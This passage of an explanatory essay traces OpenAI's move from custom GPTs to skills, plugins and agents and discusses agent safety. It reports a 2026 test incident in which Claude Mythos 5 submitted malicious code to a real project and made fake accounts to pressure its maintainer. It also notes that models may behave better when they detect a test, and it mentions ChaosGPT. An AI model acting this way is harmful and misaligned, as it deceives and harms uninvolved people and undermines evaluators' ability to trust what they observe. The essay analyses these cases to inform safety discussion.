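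Skills come closest to the selector that Mowshowitz found missing. A skill is a saved set of instructions, sometimes with examples or code. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can use a skill without being asked. The skill's name and description help ChatGPT determine when it is relevant. *ChatGPT Skills*, a help page from California State University, Chico, gives the example of a student who pastes in lecture notes and asks for a study guide. If the student has installed a skill for that purpose, ChatGPT can find and follow it. This is much like the homework helper Mowshowitz imagined, except that the student doesn't have to open it.

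Skills can also go into plugins. OpenAI reused that name for a new kind of package that can combine skills with connections to services such as Slack, and opened a directory of them on 9 July 2026, according to Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?*. ChatGPT uses an installed plugin whenever it seems relevant, as OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains, and users can still call one by name. Users have to install a plugin first, so ChatGPT chooses from a collection that they or an employer put together.

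### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI first named a different successor, workspace agents for organisations, which it launched in April 2026. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as "an evolution of GPTs". They run on Codex, the company's coding agent, and keep working unattended. One of OpenAI's example agents collects figures every Friday, draws charts and writes a summary. A team can require its agent to ask permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email. Rippling, a software company, reported that an agent now does work that used to take each sales representative five to six hours a week, although OpenAI chose that testimonial for its own announcement.

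OpenAI promised that customers would soon be able to convert their GPTs into workspace agents, but in September it announced a move to plugins instead. It had already stopped people with personal accounts, including those on paid plans, from making new GPTs. That restriction was in place by 18 August, when a forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted it. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October.

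OpenAI scheduled the standard Enterprise retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026. Komando (2026), in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems*, gives ordinary users the same date and warns that GPTs and their pages will then become unavailable, though old conversations will remain. In its October notices, OpenAI gave government workspaces under the US security programme FedRAMP, and companies with an approved delay, until 11 February 2027. Januschewsky found a date of 28 February in a newer version of the company's guidance.

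The move keeps most of what a creator wrote. Instructions become a skill, and uploaded files and connected apps go into the new plugin. Actions and the creator's choice of model do not transfer. Each plugin also starts private, so the startup mentor would question people the same way, but only its owner could use it until they shared it again. People who used someone else's GPT cannot convert it. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. By mid-October, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about access after the move had 44 replies.

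Thompson was therefore right that users would not keep choosing among separate chatbots. He had also suggested that the whole approach might lead nowhere, but OpenAI kept the part that Mowshowitz and Mollick valued, instructions that someone writes once and other people can use. Komando reports that Google is making a similar change by replacing Gems, its customised chatbots, with reusable instructions that it also calls skills.

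The new plugins can do more than the GPTs they replace. Some let ChatGPT respond to an event, such as a change to a document, and users can schedule tasks. The startup mentor GPT that Altman demonstrated ran only when a founder opened it. As a plugin with access to the company's accounts, it could check sales every Monday and ask the founder questions without waiting to be opened.

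## What the move toward agents meant for safety

Most of Mowshowitz's few remarks on safety are about what might happen if agents began to work. A simple agent would be a plugin that checks a company's sales every Monday without being reminded. OpenAI offered ordinary users nothing like that in November 2023, but it released the Assistants API for developers and called it a first step toward "agent-like experiences" in their own apps.

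### How the Assistants API worked

A developer who wanted a chatbot in an app used to have to store each conversation, resend it with every message and build a search system for documents. The Assistants API took over these chores. The process went as follows, according to OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive*:

1. The developer defines an assistant by choosing a model, writing instructions and selecting tools. Later versions allowed up to 128 tools.
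2. The developer's program opens a thread, a conversation stored on OpenAI's servers, and adds the user's messages to it.
3. The program starts a run, in which the model reads the thread and works on a reply.
4. During the run, the model may write and run code, search uploaded files or request one of the developer's own functions.
5. The model adds its answer to the thread, and the program shows it to the user.

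Requesting a function matters most for safety because it lets the model affect something outside the conversation. OpenAI's Romain Huet demonstrated this at the keynote, according to VoiceTube's transcript, by telling a voice assistant to pick five attendees at random and give each of them $500 in OpenAI credits. The model could only output the name of a function Huet had written, with details such as the recipients and the amount. The run then paused until Huet's program had issued the credits and returned a result, after which the assistant announced that it was done. If the program had not responded, the run would have expired after about ten minutes. If Huet had written the program to refuse any total above $1,000, the five gifts, worth $2,500 in total, would not have gone through.

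The developer's program also controls what the model learns about the outcome. In OpenAI's *Assistants Function Calling*, the sample program answers a request for San Francisco's weather with a fixed temperature of 57 degrees and a 6% chance of rain, without looking anything up. The model then uses those numbers in its answer.

This arrangement is only as safe as the program. Huet then asked the assistant to give everyone in the audience $500 and left the stage while the function was still running. Shortly before, his colleague Jessica Shieh had shown a custom GPT that needed her permission to read her calendar. OpenAI had built that permission request into ChatGPT. With the Assistants API, each developer had to decide whether to add one, and Altman said about two million developers were building on OpenAI's API.

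### Why Mowshowitz was both doubtful and nervous

Mowshowitz's doubts came from AutoGPT, a program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user gave it a goal, and GPT-4 listed the tasks needed to reach it, put them in order, carried one out, saved the result and revised the list. In *On AutoGPT* (April 2023), Mowshowitz noted that it had become the top project on the code-sharing site GitHub. He wrote that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he then conceded that some people found it useful for market research. AutoGPT strayed from its goal, repeated itself and left work half finished.

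Mowshowitz wrote, "Agents are where claims of utility go to die", and he expected most such claims to keep failing even if some agents started to work. He was still nervous, because OpenAI knew its own models better than anyone. He added that if agents worked far better than anyone expected, it would not be especially good news for human survival.

He had explained the fear behind this joke more fully in April, in *On AutoGPT*. He would have preferred AI systems that answer questions and pursue no goals, but he thought people would turn them into agents regardless. Someone had already set up ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. It was harmless because the model was weak. Mowshowitz therefore wanted people to build agents early, while their failures did little damage and could serve as warnings. Otherwise there might be an "agent overhang", in which a very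 capable model suddenly becomes an agent because somebody finally writes the code. When LessWrong, a forum where many readers discuss AI risk, selected the post for wider attention, the moderator singled out this idea in the comments.

Mowshowitz also wrote in the DevDay post that when GPT-5 arrived, all this infrastructure would already be in place and would "suddenly get very interesting". Suppose a shop builds an assistant on GPT-4 Turbo that can read customers' emails and issue refunds. The assistant makes so many mistakes that the shop uses it only for routine cases. Then a much better model comes out, and the shop's developer changes the one line of code that names the model. The new model can read every email and issue refunds, although the shop granted that access with a weaker model in mind. If thousands of companies do this in the same week, AI gains a good deal of practical power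 without anyone connecting it to any new systems.

In November Mowshowitz pictured the agent overhang in reverse, with the connections in place before the strong model. In April he had pictured the model coming first. In either case, progress that looks gradual can end in a jump when the missing half arrives.

Mowshowitz discussed an essay by Sarah Constantin, who doubted that a better model and better code would be enough to produce a dangerous agent. She argued that such an agent would need to understand cause and effect, and to hold on to a goal even as its picture of the world changed. She thought AI was nowhere near either, and did not expect such a system in the 2020s. Mowshowitz wished he found this convincing. He expected better models to understand cause and effect, and thought that years of tinkering by "the whole internet" would produce agents that stuck to their goals about as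 well as people do.

### OpenAI's case for moving slowly

At the keynote, Altman said OpenAI believed that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to deal with AI's safety problems. He called custom GPTs and assistants precursors to agents, which would gradually become able to plan and take more complex actions. He wanted people to start using them now to get a feel for what was coming. In its written announcement of custom GPTs, OpenAI added that moving toward agents would require careful safety work and time for society to adapt.

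This is close to what Mowshowitz had argued in April. Both wanted people to encounter weak agents before strong ones. But releasing tools gradually does not make progress gradual if the models improve in leaps, the difficulty his GPT-5 remark raises. Early warnings also help only if companies act on them, and Mowshowitz doubted that they would. He had predicted that outside testers would find behaviour in a GPT-5-level model that everyone involved would once have considered disqualifying. He expected the company to then announce some safeguards, redefine what was acceptable and release the model anyway.

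After the event, Casey Newton asked Altman which actions OpenAI was comfortable letting GPT-4 take on the internet. According to Platformer, Altman replied that clear, direct actions were fine for now, but anything involving high-level planning was not. This distinction separates sending one message from running a company, but it is less useful for the work in between, where a series of direct actions can amount to a plan. For example, Newton had just built a custom GPT that checked his columns for errors, and he imagined a later version that would also move the text into his publishing system, write and publish promotional posts, and report daily on how those posts had done.

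OpenAI also had limited control over where the planning happened. AutoGPT's planning loop was ordinary code wrapped around GPT-4, and any developer with access to the API could write something similar. A rule for OpenAI's own products would not have stopped them.

Newton thought many of the most pressing safety problems would arrive with agents. He listed stock market manipulation, convincing phishing messages tailored to each victim, and discrimination and invasions of privacy by systems connected to facial recognition. He also expected consequences nobody could yet imagine as huge numbers of AI systems interacted online. His own copy editor could one day run a network of blogs, with a daily advertising budget, to weaken support for Ukraine. Mowshowitz had quoted a similar but more general warning about misuse from Mollick.

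Newton and Mollick worried mostly about what people would do with agents. Mowshowitz shared this worry but also feared that agents could cause harm while pursuing an innocent goal, a possibility Newton considered outlandish in its extreme form. Mowshowitz left open whether safety training survives fine-tuning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's vision* mentions research showing that even a little fine-tuning could severely weaken a model's safeguards.

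### DevDay and the board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman eleven days after the conference, and some reporters soon connected the two events. Kara Swisher, whose posts on the firing Gruber (2023) discussed, and Alex Heath of The Verge reported that the launch had been too much for the people at OpenAI most concerned about safety. *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) described a wider disagreement over Altman's drive to make OpenAI the leading AI business, which some employees saw as a betrayal of its mission.

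The evidence that DevDay caused the firing is weak. These accounts appeared within days, when little was certain. Fortune (2023) reported other theories on the day of the firing, including OpenAI's spending and a separate investment fund that Altman had been raising. That weekend, Fortune still described the cause as unclear. The board's official complaint was about Altman's candour and did not mention products. The following year, former board member Helen Toner complained, among other things, that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). ChatGPT came out almost a year before DevDay, so the board's distrust began before the conference, though the conference may have added to it.

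Mowshowitz returned to the crisis in *OpenAI #12* (2025), rejecting what he called a "false narrative" spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone worried about losing control of AI. He thought the best account was an article by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. Its headline refers to "secrets and misdirection", which again suggests that the main issue was Altman's honesty with the board.

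### What agents did next

Mowshowitz's scepticism held up for about two years. In April 2023 he had guessed that agents would start to matter economically once they ran on something like GPT-4.5, or in roughly a year if that model took a long time. This was too early. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025*, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was still describing the change as about to happen.

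OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Many people found it disappointing, and Mowshowitz worried that officials in Washington would wrongly conclude that AI progress had stalled. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), introduced two months after the release, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The infrastructure already in place for agents now had a stronger model to run, but the best agent still succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

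In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a much higher score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz had quoted the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad, who thought the ultimate test of an agent was whether it could make money. Mowshowitz had asked whether anyone would agree in advance to treat success on that test as an alarm. The index is easier than Masad's test because the agents do not have to find clients or manage a budget. But an agent that can complete two in five paid projects to a professional standard can do far more than AutoGPT could, and people can no longer dismiss claims for agents as readily as Mowshowitz did in 2023.

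Companies now let agents do much more, too. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. An agent that decides when to act has to do some planning. Altman had described his 2023 limit as OpenAI's position for the time being, and the company has since gone beyond it.

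Mowshowitz's nervousness looks more justified after an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was assessing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had left internet access on and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. In its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute said it found no resulting harm.

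The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, but the model attacked no less often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. In the comments on *On AutoGPT*, one reader had imagined a similar case, in which an agent's logs fill up with warnings that it is doing something bad while the part of the program that tracks the goal keeps directing it to continue. Another reader had been more hopeful, arguing that a developer could tell an agent to make money and also avoid hurting people. The institute did not test that exact instruction, but its results suggest that a model's ability to recognise harm is not enough to prevent it.

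Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their outputs also described the situation as a test more often, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they detect signs of a test.

### Better models or better connections

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, weeks after Mythos 5 attacked the software project, and developers now use the Responses API instead. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, conversations replace threads and responses replace runs. Prompts saved by developers were supposed to replace assistants, but OpenAI is already phasing out saved prompts too. The developer's own code now manages the cycle in which the model requests a tool, receives the result and continues.

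The service that Mowshowitz considered ready for GPT-5 therefore did not last, but models still request functions and developers' programs still carry them out, so a refund function from 2023 needs only modest changes to work today. Replacing the model is as easy as he supposed. In the guide's sample code, a single line selects GPT-6 Astra. Use of OpenAI's API also grew from 200 million tokens per minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025, according to figures from Altman that Willison recorded at that year's DevDay.

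But better models probably account for most of what agents have gained. Developers had been able to connect models to outside services for two years when the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Thirteen months later, the top score was more than sixteen times higher. Anthropic's results also show GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5 both scoring about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score, although any developer could have connected all three models to the same services. One programmer tried three times to set up a team of agents to work on software together. With GPT-3.5, the agents lost track of the task within seconds. With OpenAI's later o3, they spent most of their time keeping one another on task, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the team more or less worked.

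The tools also improved over the same period, so the gain did not come from the models alone. In 2023 Nathan Labenz suggested that the most useful combination would be a model that could see web pages and operate a browser, and Mowshowitz linked to vimGPT, an early attempt at this. The Responses API now offers web search and computer control as standard features. Remote Labor Index scores do not show how much of the gain came from tools like these.

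An agent's connections matter more for the harm it can do. Mythos 5 had the skill to write malicious code, but it could reach a stranger's project only because the testers had left it connected to the internet. For the shop with the refund assistant, changing the model therefore also changes what the existing permissions allow. Before switching, its developer can lower the refund limit or require a person's approval, but the API does not enforce either step.
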